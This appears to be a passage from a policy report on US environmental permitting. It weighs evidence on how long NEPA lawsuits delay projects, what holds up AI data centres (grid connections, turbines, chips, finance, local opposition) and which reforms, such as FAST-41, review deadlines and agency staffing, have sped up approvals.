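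The Breakthrough Institute concludes that NEPA litigation "overwhelmingly functions as a form of delay", but its own figures only partly support this. The ten busiest groups won 26% of their appeals, about six percentage points more than plaintiffs in general. If they filed weak cases just to cause delay, one would expect them to win less often. An earlier study by David Adelman and Robert Glicksman, summarised by Bennon and Wilson, also found that environmental plaintiffs won more often than others. But a group with a reasonable case can still welcome the delay. Win rates also leave out settlements, which ended about 35% of the district court cases in the earlier study.

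Both datasets cover far more than infrastructure. Public land management, where forest projects were the largest group, made up 37% of the appeals, and energy projects made up 29%. Impact statements are about 1% of NEPA reviews but accounted for 37% of the district court rulings, so large projects are overrepresented in court.

### How long the cases last

The median project in the Breakthrough Institute's larger dataset spent 19 months in court, and 7% spent more than six years. Liscow gives a median, before any appeal, of 18 months for suits that fail on every point and two and a half years for suits that succeed on one. Cases in which the agency made a mistake therefore tend to last longer.

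Advocates also quote longer figures, which measure something else.

| Length | Starts | Ends | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 year (typical) | Filing | District court ruling | Solar and wind projects |
| 19 months (median) | Filing | End of the case | All projects in the larger Breakthrough dataset |
| 3 years (median) | Agency's final approval | Final court decision | Energy projects in the same dataset |
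| 4.2 years (mean) | Publication of the study | End of the appeal | Appeals from 2013 to 2022 |

The three-year figure includes the time before anyone sued, usually less than six months. The 4.2-year figure also includes the time between the study and the suit, and it excludes cases that ended in the district court. Resources for the Future found that an appeal typically added at least two years, so a sample of appeals alone will show longer delays than lawsuits in general.

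### Whether work stops during a lawsuit

A lawsuit stops construction only if a judge issues an injunction or cancels the permit, or if the developer or its lenders decide to wait. The Breakthrough Institute reported in 2024 that litigation delayed energy projects by 3.9 years on average. Adelman and colleagues criticise it for not checking whether a court had ordered anyone to stop. They say court-ordered halts are the exception, and cite the Dakota Access pipeline, where oil kept flowing after the tribes won in court.

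At first sight, lawsuits barely delayed the renewable projects in the Resources for the Future study. Projects that opponents sued over took an average of 41.2 months to go from approval to operation, compared with 40.9 for the others. Developers finished and started running four of the 12 solar projects before the appeals courts had ruled.

That near-tie comes from averaging two opposite results. Solar projects with a lawsuit started operating about 15 months sooner than those without one, while wind projects with a lawsuit seem to have taken about 16 months longer. Lawsuits do not speed up solar farms; many of the solar projects challenged in court were rushing to meet a federal deadline for loan guarantees, which probably explains their speed. The sample was too small for the researchers to separate these effects statistically.

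The average also leaves out projects that never opened. The study reports three terminations that lawsuits helped to cause and long delays to six more projects. The count of terminations seems too low because it omits Whistling Ridge, a wind farm project that ended in July 2024 after a court fight that the researchers say played a major role.

One early court order can be enough to stop a project at its original site. In 2010 the Quechan Tribe won a temporary halt to the Imperial Valley solar project on federal land in California. The developers sold the project within a few months, and the buyer moved it to nearby farmland.

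Court-ordered halts may also be more common than "exception" suggests. Federal agencies reported an average of 115 NEPA suits and 32 injunctions a year between 2001 and 2013, more than one injunction for every four suits, in a survey that Bennon and Wilson cite. The survey was inconsistent from year to year and covered every kind of project. Adelman and colleagues accept that judges often pause projects before construction starts, but say that these pauses can be short.

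A lawsuit can last much longer than the injunction it produces, as happened with a forest project in California. The Forest Service planned to thin and burn about 7,000 acres of the Mendocino National Forest to reduce the risk of wildfire. An environmental group sued in September 2013 over the project's effect on the northern spotted owl, and the case ended in June 2019, when the appeals court sided with the agency. An injunction was in force for only about 13 of those 69 months, but the work had not properly begun when a huge fire burned the whole site in 2020. The Breakthrough Institute cites the project as an argument against NEPA suits, but acknowledges that nobody can tell how much the thinning would have helped.

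Private developers may hold back in the same way. A bank may refuse to lend money for a pipeline until a lawsuit over the permit ends, because a judge might cancel the permit after the pipe is in the ground. This can happen even if no court has ordered a pause. None of these studies measured how often it does.

### An average of about five months

Multiplying Bennon and Wilson's 28% chance of a lawsuit by the Breakthrough Institute's median of 19 months gives a rough estimate of the average time a large project spends in court:

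0.28 × 19 months ≈ 5.3 months

The same sum gives about 12 months for solar, 10 for pipelines, seven for wind and six for power lines.

This estimate combines two datasets that cover different projects. The 28% covers large transport and energy projects with an impact statement, while the 19 months covers many kinds of projects, including many forest projects that had a shorter study. A true average would also need the mean length of a case, which is probably higher than the median because a few cases last very long.

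The five-month figure overstates the building time that projects lose, because some developers keep working while a suit is pending. It is also not typical, since on these figures 72% of projects spend no time in court and most of the rest spend a year or more. If 7% of the cases last more than six years, about 2% of all large projects (one in 50) are in court that long. If 26% of the cases end with an order to redo the study, about 7% of all large projects (one in 14) receive such an order, assuming one ruling for each project.

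A government that wants many projects can plan around an average delay of five months, since most of them will finish on time. But a developer with one pipeline has to consider the chance of a six-year case, and may demand a higher return or drop a marginal project. Counts of months in court don't include higher borrowing costs or abandoned plans.

Developers sometimes make concessions to avoid being sued. Planners of Boston's "Big Dig" highway tunnels signed more than 1,500 agreements to reduce or offset the project's effects, partly to avoid lawsuits, and these agreements accounted for half the project's cost. Several solar developers in California set aside land for wildlife under agreements with national environmental groups that had not sued.

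These estimates describe lawsuits under the old law. Under BAAJA, a NEPA suit can no longer cancel a permit, so a case of the same length should delay construction less. The 150-day filing deadline may matter less, because plaintiffs in the Resources for the Future sample filed 22 of 27 federal cases within 120 days of the agency's decision.

### Faster reviews can lead to more lawsuits

In 2010 the Interior Department put 34 renewable energy projects on a fast track so they could qualify for stimulus money. Projects seeking loan guarantees had to start construction by 30 September 2011. The Bureau of Land Management finished reviewing 15 solar projects between autumn 2010 and mid-2011. Opponents sued over ten solar and three wind projects from the fast-track list. A group that sued over several solar farms blamed the rush for poor studies and poor consultation with tribes.

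Resources for the Future found no new suits filed after 2014 against the bureau's reviews of renewable projects. Plaintiffs may have stopped suing after losing most of the earlier cases. The bureau and developers may also have learned to consult tribes and local groups sooner and to avoid sensitive sites. The researchers could not tell which factor mattered most.

Ruple and Race found a similar pattern across government, where agencies that took longer on their reviews faced fewer lawsuits. Bennon and Wilson's explanation fits that pattern equally well, since private developers may accept a higher risk of a lawsuit in exchange for a quick review. Neither finding proves that shorter reviews cause lawsuits, but estimates of the months they save should be reduced to account for the extra risk. The Institute for Progress, which favours faster permitting, also thinks the deadlines Congress set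 in 2023 could increase total delay by making studies easier to challenge in court.

### The loop, and ways to break it

The most damaging cases return to court more than once. An agency studies and approves a project, opponents sue, and a judge finds a gap in the study and cancels the approval. Once the agency fills the gap and approves the project again, opponents can sue over the new decision. Institute for Progress' *Breaking the NEPA Litigation Doom Loop* (2026), named for this cycle, cites as one example Cardinal-Hickory Creek, a power line meant to connect 161 renewable energy projects to the grid. Courts halted it twice in five years, even though it had a full environmental impact statement.

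A power line across the James River in Virginia took more than seven years to permit. Dominion Energy switched it on in February 2019. Three days later, the D.C. Circuit ruled that the Army Corps of Engineers should have studied the line's effects more thoroughly, and cancelled the permit. That left 17 steel towers in the river without legal authorisation. Taking them down would have cost tens of millions of dollars and threatened the power supply to 600,000 people, and Dominion might have had to put them back in the same place after a new study. A lower court judge let the line keep running while the Corps did the further review, which was still going on in February 2026.

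The Institute for Progress says the test judges use to decide whether to cancel a permit is so open-ended that two judges could reach opposite results on the same facts. The institute sets out four replacements for the test.

1. Congress could bar courts from cancelling permits over NEPA errors at all. The SPEED Act took this approach and gave agencies up to 180 days to correct a faulty study while the project went ahead. Developers would know where they stood, but an agency that skipped its review altogether would face the same order as one that answered a single comment badly.

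2. Courts could leave permits in force by default and cancel them only in extreme cases, such as when an agency did no review, shut out the public or ignored an obvious danger. Lawyers would then fight over what counts as extreme.

3. Courts could cancel a permit only if the mistake might have changed the agency's decision. Plaintiffs would have to explain in their comments how it mattered. This is close to Liscow's proposal and to the German rule he cites. It works badly if the agency wrote no impact statement, because there may have been no comment period and the judge has little evidence of what a full study would have found.

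4. A developer could keep building if it put up enough money to repair any damage that the corrected study revealed. This makes the developer pay for the risk, but money cannot restore a burial ground or an old forest.

Other researchers at the institute favour a time limit that would bar courts from stopping a project over NEPA more than four years after its review began.

The strongest example against the first option is a detention centre in Florida nicknamed "Alligator Alcatraz". In a preliminary ruling, a district judge found that the government had paved 20 acres of the Big Cypress National Preserve without any NEPA review. If the SPEED Act had been law, a judge who reached that conclusion at the end of the case could have ordered a study but not closed the site. Congress still chose a version of the first option in BAAJA. The Institute for Progress supported the law, although it had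 warned in February 2026 that this approach would weaken accountability.

Changing the final order does not help a developer whose project a judge halts at the start of the case. A preliminary injunction can last until the ruling, and plaintiffs often pay nothing if they lose, because many judges waive the bond that would cover the developer's costs. The institute suggests requiring the bond, and presuming that harm is not urgent if plaintiffs wait more than 30 days after the approval to ask for an injunction. Large bonds would deter weak requests, but would also shut out residents who have strong cases but little money.

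It also proposes that judges multiply the plaintiff's chances of winning on each issue. A plaintiff that must win on five issues, with a 75% chance on each, would have about a 24% chance of winning the case (0.75 to the fifth power) and would not get an injunction. This calculation assumes that the issues are independent. If a judge who agrees with the plaintiff on one issue is more likely to agree on the others, the true chance is higher.

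Before BAAJA ruled out preliminary injunctions for NEPA violations alone, Congress had already made some injunctions harder to get. For large projects on the FAST-41 timetable, the U.S. Code requires courts to consider possible job losses before halting work and bars them from presuming that those losses can be reversed later.

All these changes concern NEPA, but many suits also rely on other laws. A judge has a much better reason to stop a pipeline for jeopardising an endangered fish than for a gap in its environmental report. A federal rule on NEPA remedies would also not apply to state-law cases in state courts. A labour organisation's challenge to the air permit of Casa Diablo IV, a geothermal plant in California, delayed it by about seven years. In Iowa, a neighbour's suit has held up the Coggon solar farm for several years. A data centre developer that builds on private land and generates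 its own power is more likely to face a state case like these than a NEPA suit.

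## What holds up AI data centres

A faster review or a shorter lawsuit lets an AI data centre open sooner only if no other step under way at the same time takes longer. For a large site, the slower step could be construction, connecting to the grid, or securing power equipment, chips, workers or funding. Much of the data on these steps comes from firms that sell forecasts to investors and developers.

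### How fast the buildings go up

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, tracks the largest AI data centres using satellite images, local permits and company disclosures. Its *AI data centers* reports that the biggest go from empty land to operation in under two years. Times in Epoch's database range from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to the property news site GlobeSt (2026). Five campuses of at least one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear plant, were due to open in 2026, according to Quartz (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI aimed to get one of them, Colossus 2 in Memphis, to that size within 12 months.

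These dates are estimates. Epoch AI counts from when land clearing becomes visible or a local permit shows that work has begun. It assumes a site starts running 150 days after the roof is finished, unless the cooling or power equipment is still missing.

The clock also leaves out what the developer did before clearing the land, such as buying it, getting it rezoned and applying for power. A new site can take more than four years from land purchase to delivery, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026). All three work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the industry. If construction takes two of those years, preparation takes at least as long, and some of that time goes on permits.

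### Waiting for the grid

Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh told Fortune (2026) that access to power was probably among the top five bottlenecks for American data centres, if not the first. She said companies typically ask for a gigawatt within two years, but supplying it can take much longer. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity, but its paper *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* assumes this without trying to prove it.

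The most widely quoted figures on grid delays come from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a government research centre in California. Its researchers collect the public waiting lists of grid operators and utilities, and fill some gaps with unpublished data (*Queued Up*, 2025). Their July 2026 edition covers areas with about 98% of US generating capacity. Power plants that signed a connection agreement in 2025 had waited a median of well over three years, according to a summary by the American Public Power Association. The median time from the first request to operation was more than five years. In 2005 it was 20 months, according to Advanced Energy United (2026), a business association that wants faster connections.

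The five-year figure describes power plants, though people often quote it as the wait for data centres. It also includes construction and any time the developer spent on permits and finance after signing the agreement. The queue contains many plants that nobody will build. Of the capacity requested between 2000 and 2020, developers had withdrawn 75% by the end of 2025, and only 13% was running.

The queues of power plants waiting to connect to the grid still matter to data centres, because a region short of electricity cannot take on a gigawatt customer until new plants connect. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) reports that timelines shortened in the first half of 2026 and that the queue shrank by 3.5%, to 1,919 gigawatts.

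There is less evidence on how long data centres themselves wait. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, says grid connections can take five to ten years in many places. Business Ghana's *Data centers now attract more investment than finding new oil supplies* reports an IEA finding that waits in northern Virginia can last a decade. These are the longer waits, and developers can look elsewhere. In Texas, power plants that reached construction in 2025 had taken an average of 2.9 years to get through the queue, against more than seven in California and New York, according to *2026 ISO Dynamics and Market Trends* by Enverus, a company that sells energy data.

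In Texas, the problem is speculative requests for power. Large customers, about three-quarters of them data centres, had asked the state's grid operator for 63 gigawatts by December 2024 and, according to the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), for more than 230 by January 2026. By April the total was above 410 gigawatts, nearly five times the state's record peak demand. Knuhtsen and colleagues class 311 gigawatts of that as "phantom" demand, from projects that will probably never exist. Engineers may have to study a speculative request as carefully as a serious one. Texas has since required large customers to prove that they control their site and to pay at least $100,000 for a study, and speculative filings have slowed.

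A December 2025 newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use* argued that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) accepts that energy is the bottleneck but argues that the United States already has the electricity and struggles to deliver it to data centres. If that is right, permits for power lines matter more than permits for power plants.

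### Turbines and transformers

A developer who cannot wait for the grid can build a power plant on site, but the equipment is also slow to arrive. The IEA estimates that a gas turbine takes around five years to be delivered and a transformer, which changes the voltage of electricity, two to three. Industry leaders surveyed for the IEA's *Rising component prices and supply chain pressures* reported waits of up to four years for the largest transformers, twice as long as in 2021. Energy Central's *AI-Driven Demand for Gas Turbines Risks a New Energy Crunch*, citing Bloomberg, reports that three companies make more than 70% of the world's gas turbines and that some American utilities are booking deliveries for 2030.

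Data centres are not the main reason for the turbine shortage. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter by a reviewer of the agency's first AI report, quotes the IEA as saying data centres were "not the direct cause" of the surge in orders. Their developers are competing with utilities that need turbines to supply other customers.

Some developers have avoided the turbine queue by buying smaller machines. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will run on more than 500 gas engines of 4.25 megawatts each, with no grid connection, according to SemiAnalysis. That comes to at least 2,125 megawatts, for 1,400 megawatts of computing equipment. Cooling uses some of the difference, and without the grid as backup the site needs spare engines for when others fail. The IEA calculates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that a reliable on-site gas plant needs 30% to 70% more capacity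 than the data centre demands.

American developers plan 47 gigawatts of on-site gas power, according to *Key questions on energy and AI*, a set of IEA slides (Kauf, 2026). The agency's satellite tracking suggests that about a fifth of these projects have started clearing land or building. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States, but doubts that it is a faster way for the industry as a whole to get power.

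On-site generation also makes the developer more dependent on permits, because construction may have to wait until a regulator approves the gas plant's emissions. SemiAnalysis warns that permitting for on-site power can take a long time and has already delayed some sites. If engines arrive in months rather than years, the developer is more likely to end up waiting for the air permit or the gas pipeline.

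### Chips, labour and money

Once a data centre has a building and power, it still needs servers. Their AI chips depend on high-bandwidth memory, a fast type that takes three times as much factory capacity to make as ordinary memory. The IEA expects the memory shortage to last at least until the end of 2027, partly because a new chip factory takes about two years to start production. Analysts it cites estimate that memory makers can supply enough for about 25 gigawatts of AI servers a year worldwide through 2027.

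No American permit reform can raise that limit in time. While the limit holds, a data centre that opens sooner may take servers that would have gone to another site, so fast-tracking could change where the computing happens without adding much to the total. For a government that wants the servers at home, that may be reason enough to fast-track permits.

Goldman Sachs analysts say shortages of labour and supplies are the most common causes of delay. They estimate that building typically takes 18 to 24 months after a developer gets its permits. In 2026 they forecast that about 60% of the capacity due in the next year would open on time, and about half of the capacity due over the next two years.

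A lack of money has not yet stopped much construction. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs about $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. By early 2026 the big technology companies had committed $969 billion, two-thirds of it for leases that had not started, according to a Moody's analysis that Fortune (2026) reported in March. They have begun selling bonds because their cash no longer covers the spending. In an August 2026 study of the AI company Anthropic, Epoch still concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. The IEA thinks the pace of building will depend on whether investors keep expecting good returns.

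Developers pay so much for speed because delay is expensive. If the $14 billion of buildings and power equipment for a one-gigawatt site stood idle for a year, interest at 5% would cost $700 million, before counting lost revenue. A developer may therefore be willing to buy expensive on-site power to open a year earlier.

### How many projects are late

Sightline Climate, a research firm, predicted in February 2026 that 30% to 50% of the large data centres due that year would be late because of power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition. It counted 140 projects worldwide totalling at least 16 gigawatts, of which only five gigawatts were under construction (Latitude Media, 2026). A year earlier, 26% of 110 projects had been late and another 10% had quietly changed their opening dates (Semafor, *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages*, 2026). Sightline also found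 that developers who had signed contracts for power and equipment early were opening sites rapidly (Axios, *Global AI data center boom hits delays*, 2026).

News outlets turned Sightline's forecast into the claim that half of American data centres were late or cancelled. Knuhtsen and colleagues reject that claim, saying that the two largest cloud companies alone had more than five gigawatts under construction and that Sightline's list is full of speculative announcements. SemiAnalysis's own forecast of the capacity that the biggest companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 had moved by only about 1% in six months, and its forecast for leased sites by less than 5%.

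SemiAnalysis sells a competing dataset, so it gains from discrediting Sightline's. Even so, both firms may be right about what they measured. Many announced projects are late, but the companies that do most of the building are roughly on schedule. Those companies' progress matters more for AI capacity, because projects announced by developers with no land, customer or power were never likely to be built.

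Inexperienced builders also set unrealistic schedules. DataOne, which was building a site in New Jersey for the cloud company Nebius, planned to finish the first 50 megawatts in four months. Suppliers delivered late, and installing the cooling equipment took far longer than putting up the walls. SemiAnalysis estimates that the job took 10 or 11 months, which is still very fast for the industry. The developer Core Scientific blamed successive delays at a site in Denton, Texas, on permitting problems, a redesign and bad weather.

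### When a faster review saves time

The table collects the main waiting times. The power line figure comes from the George Washington University study of federal permits.

| Step | Time | Who measured it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Build a data centre after permits | 18–24 months | Goldman Sachs, analysts' estimate |
| Power plant, from grid request to operation | More than 5 years (median) | Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, grid operators' queues |
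| Gas turbine delivery | About 5 years | IEA, from industry data |
| Transformer delivery | 2–3 years, up to 4 for the largest | IEA, industry data and a survey |
| Impact statement for a power line | 44 months (median) | George Washington University, federal permitting dashboard |

A data centre might need a five-year grid connection, a two-year federal review and two years of construction, which cannot start until the review ends. If the developer applies for the connection and the review on the same day, the building will be ready after four years, but the site cannot open until the connection is finished after five. If the agency cut the review to one year, the building would be ready after three years, but the site would still open after five.

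Opening date = the longer of (connection) and (review + construction)

Suppose a data centre's grid connection takes five years, while its permit review is followed by two years of construction. The data centre would open after five years whether the review took two years or one, because review and construction would be finished before the connection. The shorter review would save time only if the connection took less than four years. If the connection took three and a half years, the saving would be six months.

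The answer changes if the connection has to wait for a review. For example, a utility might have to build a new line across federal land before it can connect the site. If a four-year review must finish before two years of construction can start, the site opens after six years. Each year cut from the review then brings the opening forward by a year, until another step becomes the slowest. If the utility also needs a transformer that takes four years to arrive, cutting the review below two years doesn't open the site any sooner.

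| Example | What sets the date | Opens | Opens if the review is a year shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection over existing lines | Connection (5 years) | Year 5 | Year 5 |
| New power line needs review | Review (4), then construction (2) | Year 6 | Year 5 |
| On-site turbines ordered today | Turbine delivery (5) | Year 5 | Year 5 |
| Engines already in hand, new pipeline needs review | Review (2), then construction (1) | Year 3 | Year 2 |

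These are simplified cases with round numbers, and the one-year pipeline build is an assumption. But the IEA says permitting is still the main cause of delay for transmission projects, particularly in rich countries, so the second row describes a common problem. The case for fast-tracking is therefore strongest for power lines and weaker for a data centre that connects over existing lines. The gain from new lines will still come late, because a line that entered review in January 2027 and needed two years of review and two of construction would not carry power until 2031.

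### AI sites that needed a federal review

There seems to be no official count of large AI data centres that have needed a full federal impact statement. The number is probably small, because a developer on private land usually needs approval only from the county and the state. Kauf's slides show that 19 of the 21 large American sites then being built were within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people. One would expect to find private sites with existing power lines there, but some of the 21 may still have needed a federal permit.

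An appeals board paused the approval of a data centre on federal land in Nevada. The project had not had a full study of its own. NEPA will also apply to the Energy Department's four sites, though a lighter review than an impact statement may be enough.

The clearest case of federal review delaying an AI site is Project Jupiter, a campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. STACK Infrastructure is developing it for Oracle as part of Stargate, a group of data centres for OpenAI. The federal review covers a pipeline, not the campus. Knuhtsen and colleagues reconstructed the dispute from public filings.

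Oracle originally planned to power the campus with two on-site gas plants. A plant that could emit 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year would need the stricter permit for major sources, and the applications included commitments to stay just below that, at 248.90 and 249.97 tons. State regulators calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. In March 2026 they postponed their decision by three months and ordered a public hearing, after receiving about 7,155 comments. Oracle withdrew the turbines in April and applied to use fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons.

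Fuel cells also need gas, and there was no pipeline to deliver it. Under a contract signed in September 2025, one was due by 15 August 2026. The pipeline company, Transwestern, asked FERC in January for a blanket certificate, a quick approval meant for routine projects. In March New Mexico refused to let the pipeline cross state land. In April FERC staff objected that the state's historic preservation office had not signed off. Transwestern missed the deadline to fix this, and on 15 May FERC opened a full review and demanded a study of routes that avoided state land. SemiAnalysis then moved its estimate of first power from 2027 to 2029, though Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver in the first half of 2027.

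Here a delay to the pipeline delays the campus, so a shorter review would help. If FERC wrote an impact statement and took 27 months, its past median, it would decide in August 2028. Saving a year could open the campus a year sooner, if the company found a route. But some of the delay had other causes. The developers had signed a contract with an 11-month deadline before they had a route, and New Mexico's refusal was a landowner's decision that a faster federal study would not have reversed.

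### Local opposition

Public hostility to data centres has grown quickly. Heatmap describes fights in hundreds of towns, and its own poll put opposition to a nearby site at 71%. The number of projects that opponents have stopped is a better guide to delay than polling, because opposition in a poll does not by itself stop construction.

Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counted 20 American projects that opponents blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. The IEA cites this count and puts the projects' estimated value at $98 billion. That total treats a project delayed by a few months the same as one that was blocked, and the value is what developers said they would spend.

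Some governments have paused approvals of data centres. By April 2026 legislators in at least 12 states had filed bills for a moratorium, and at least four counties in Indiana had adopted one. Knuhtsen and colleagues think these measures have had almost no effect. None of the four counties had a data centre, and SemiAnalysis knew only of early-stage plans there. Maine had less than five megawatts of data centre capacity planned when its governor vetoed what would have been the first statewide moratorium. Knuhtsen and colleagues find that opponents often defeat a rezoning for a project that is still only a proposal, but rarely slow one that has money, equipment and a grid agreement. Project Jupiter is their main exception.

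Their conclusion is sound for 2026 but is little guide to later years. By their own estimate, a site can take more than four years from land purchase to delivery, so a county that refuses a rezoning in 2026 might be blocking a data centre that would have opened in 2030. A forecast of 2026 capacity would not include that loss. Goldman Sachs's analysts note that developers often apply in several regions at once and go ahead only with the best site, which softens the effect of any single refusal. Applying widely would help developers less if most counties began to refuse.

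## Which reforms have made approvals faster

Where a permit does set a project's opening date, governments have tried several ways to shorten the wait, but few researchers have tested them well. Most of the evidence compares average times before and after a reform, and other things usually changed in the same years. In *The Costs of Federal Permitting*, Bagley (2026) reviewed the research and found strong support for the claim that federal permitting is a substantial drag on building, but hardly any studies that try to separate the effect of permitting laws from other differences between projects.

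### Deadlines and page limits

The Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023, a debt-limit law, gave agencies two years to finish an impact statement and one year for an assessment, and capped the length of both. Agencies can extend the deadlines when they need more time. Developers can go to court if an agency misses a deadline without extending it, and they may now help carry out the reviews, according to Sidley's *Congress Passes Environmental Permitting Reform in Bipartisan Fiscal Responsibility Act* (2023).

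The median environmental impact statement took 2.4 years in 2021–2024, down from 3.1 in 2017–2020, the Council on Environmental Quality reported in January 2025. The share that agencies finished within two years rose from 27% to 39%. The council, then part of the Biden White House, credited $1 billion for staff and technology, its own new rules, the 2023 law, and a set of executive actions, but did not estimate how much each contributed.

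The deadlines probably explain only a small part of the speedup. A statement that took the median 2.2 years and was finished in 2024 began in 2021 or 2022, before the law existed, so the law could have hurried only its last stages. Liscow also points out that the council's rules had contained the same limits since 2020, so deadlines already applied during part of the "before" period. Legal Planet's *Will the NEPA Amendments Speed Up Permitting* (2024) adds that many statements, probably most, already fell under earlier streamlining laws.

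The size of the improvement also depends on the starting year. The council put the 2024 median 28% below the 2020 median but only 20% below the 2010 one. That implies a median of about 2.8 years in 2010 and 3.1 in 2020, so roughly a third of the improvement since 2020 reversed the slowdown of the previous decade.

Page limits had a clearer effect, though on the length of documents rather than the speed of approvals. Zapatka and Landau found that 83% of energy assessments written since the law met the 75-page limit. Impact statements became modestly shorter, but 35% still ran past 300 pages, the ceiling for the most complex projects. Zapatka and Landau did not count appendices. The limits exclude them too, so an agency can comply by moving material into them. Appendices make up much of the length of impact statements. Liscow puts the average statement at about 1,700 pages with appendices,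 up from around 400 in the late 1970s.

Bagley expects little from time limits because he attributes long reviews to fear of unpredictable judges, which an agency with a two-year deadline would still have. He thinks the defensive steps that agencies and developers take against those judges account for most of the cost of federal permitting. By this reasoning, BAAJA's ban on cancelling permits over NEPA errors should save more time than its new deadlines or its 150-day limit on lawsuits. The ban also takes more power away from courts than any other part of BAAJA.

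BAAJA nonetheless sets deadlines for nearly every stage of a review, with penalties for officials who miss them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Build a Better BAAJA* (2026) notes that agencies cannot use a shortage of staff or money as an excuse. Exceptions include events such as natural disasters and government shutdowns of more than two weeks, and the agency must prove them by clear and convincing evidence. The federation, a research and advocacy group, also wants Congress to pay for more staff. Without more staff, an office that is already behind can meet a deadline only by studying the project less or neglecting another.

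### Shared timetables and reused studies

FAST-41, the 2015 programme for large projects, leaves every permit requirement in place. Agencies agree on one public timetable, and the Permitting Council follows up when they fall behind. Joining is voluntary, and projects generally must cost more than $200 million to qualify. But the programme also cut the time limit for lawsuits from six years to two, which removed a safeguard.

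ACORE, a trade group for renewable energy, told a Senate committee that impact statements for FAST-41 projects averaged about four years by June 2024, compared with an older average of 4.5 years for all projects. But the government-wide average had fallen to 3.8 years by 2021–2024, so FAST-41 projects were no faster than average. They may be harder than most, though, since half of the FAST-41 projects that had taken longer than 4.5 years were power lines.

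The median impact statement took 30 months for projects enrolled in FAST-41 and 32 months for non-transport projects that had not enrolled, according to figures from the GW Regulatory Studies Center. The median for all projects on the federal dashboard was higher, at 41 months, mostly because of transport projects, which had a median of 53 months. A better test of the programme would compare projects costing slightly more than $200 million with similar ones costing slightly less.

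Agencies can also save time by reusing their own work. In a "tiered" review, an agency studies a whole programme or region once, then writes a shorter study for each project in it. Zapatka and Landau found that tiered impact statements were faster than ordinary ones, and that a tiered assessment was faster than the full statement it could replace. However, programmatic and tiered reviews made up only 161 of 1,326 assessments and statements for low-carbon energy.

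The figures for tiered reviews leave out the time the broad study takes, and agencies may choose easier projects for tiering. Still, a broad study can add no time to a developer's application if the agency finishes it before the developer applies. The public keeps its chance to comment, as long as the broad study is recent enough to rely on. Biden's order, since revoked, had planned a broad study for AI data centres.

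### Staff and workload

The most careful evidence on any of these reforms is about office workload. Wright (2026), in *State Capacity and Clean Energy Investment*, compared solar projects within 50 kilometres of a boundary between two districts of the Army Corps of Engineers, whose district offices handle wetland permits. Projects on either side of a boundary face similar land, weather and markets but apply to different offices.

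Wright compared each office's workload with its previous three years, leaving out energy work because a local solar boom could cause both a heavy workload and delays. When an office's workload was one standard deviation above normal, solar projects took 96 to 144 days longer to leave the grid connection queue, compared with a median of 768 days. The share of projects eventually built did not visibly change, and the estimates rule out a fall of more than about four percentage points.

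Dock permits in Florida show how such a backlog arises. In May 2012, two general permits for docks expired in the Jacksonville district while officials were still consulting about endangered species. The office then had to use other permits, many of them individual letters, for work the general permits had covered. Of its 1,785 non-energy records in 2012–2013, 1,138 were such letters. Wright offers this only as an illustration, but it suggests that BAAJA's ten-year general permits could free staff for other cases. Officials would, however, review the permits' effects half as often.

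Wright's method has weaknesses. He stops counting a project's time when it starts running or when the developer gives up, so a shorter time can mean that a project was abandoned sooner. More seriously, he searched Corps records for 1,587 of the projects and found good matches for only ten, all of them rulings on whether a wetland fell under federal control. Either the records are hard to match or most of the projects never dealt directly with the Corps. If few did, it is hard to see how a busy Corps office could delay the average project by months. The result does hold up under several checks, including one that removes all Corps records from near the solar site.

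Wright measured workload and did not observe an office that hired people, so the case for hiring is a reasonable inference from his results. Funding for the Corps's field offices fell about 17% after inflation between 2016 and 2024, while non-energy records rose 38% between 2016 and 2023. He estimates the shortfall at $35–40 million a year, and the value of the power that solar projects nationwide deliver late at $200–300 million a year. He calls that comparison illustrative because it extends his findings far beyond the boundary areas he studied.

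Extra staff would save time without removing a check, but the federal government has been cutting staff since 2025.

### The Interior Department's emergency procedures

In April 2025 the Interior Department introduced emergency procedures that allow 14 days for an environmental assessment and 28 for an impact statement. The procedures rely on the national energy emergency that Trump declared on his first day back in office. They cover oil, gas, coal, uranium, geothermal, hydropower and critical minerals, but not wind or solar.

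Interior has approved at least one assessment after 14 days of review, according to E&E News. There seems to be no public count of projects that have used the procedures, and nobody has shown that a mine or well opened sooner as a result.

The harm to the public is easier to identify, since a fortnight is too short to organise independent experts. Interior also rewrote its ordinary procedures in July 2025. Gerard (2026) recounts in *The Two Speeds of NEPA Review at Burgum's DOI* that, under the new rules, the Bureau of Land Management stopped taking public comment on some draft impact statements, ending a 46-year practice. These included statements for a mining project in Elko County, Nevada, and oil leasing in Alaska's Cook Inlet. The Center for Biological Diversity and the Sierra Club sued in December 2025. BAAJA has since written public comment into law, which may help the plaintiffs.

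### Wind and solar slowed down

During the same months the administration added steps for wind and solar. Pratt's Energy Law Report (2026) describes five actions that a group of clean energy associations challenged in court:

- Interior sent every decision on a wind or solar project through three levels of review, ending with the secretary.
- It barred wind and solar developers from a public database that developers use to check for endangered species.
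- It told officials to favour projects with the highest "capacity density", meaning the most power for the area they occupy.
- The Army Corps gave priority to permit applications from projects that scored well on the same measure.
- Interior's lawyers adopted a stricter reading of the law on offshore wind.

About 95% of American solar capacity stands on private land, but the database ban and the Corps's priorities could still reach those projects.

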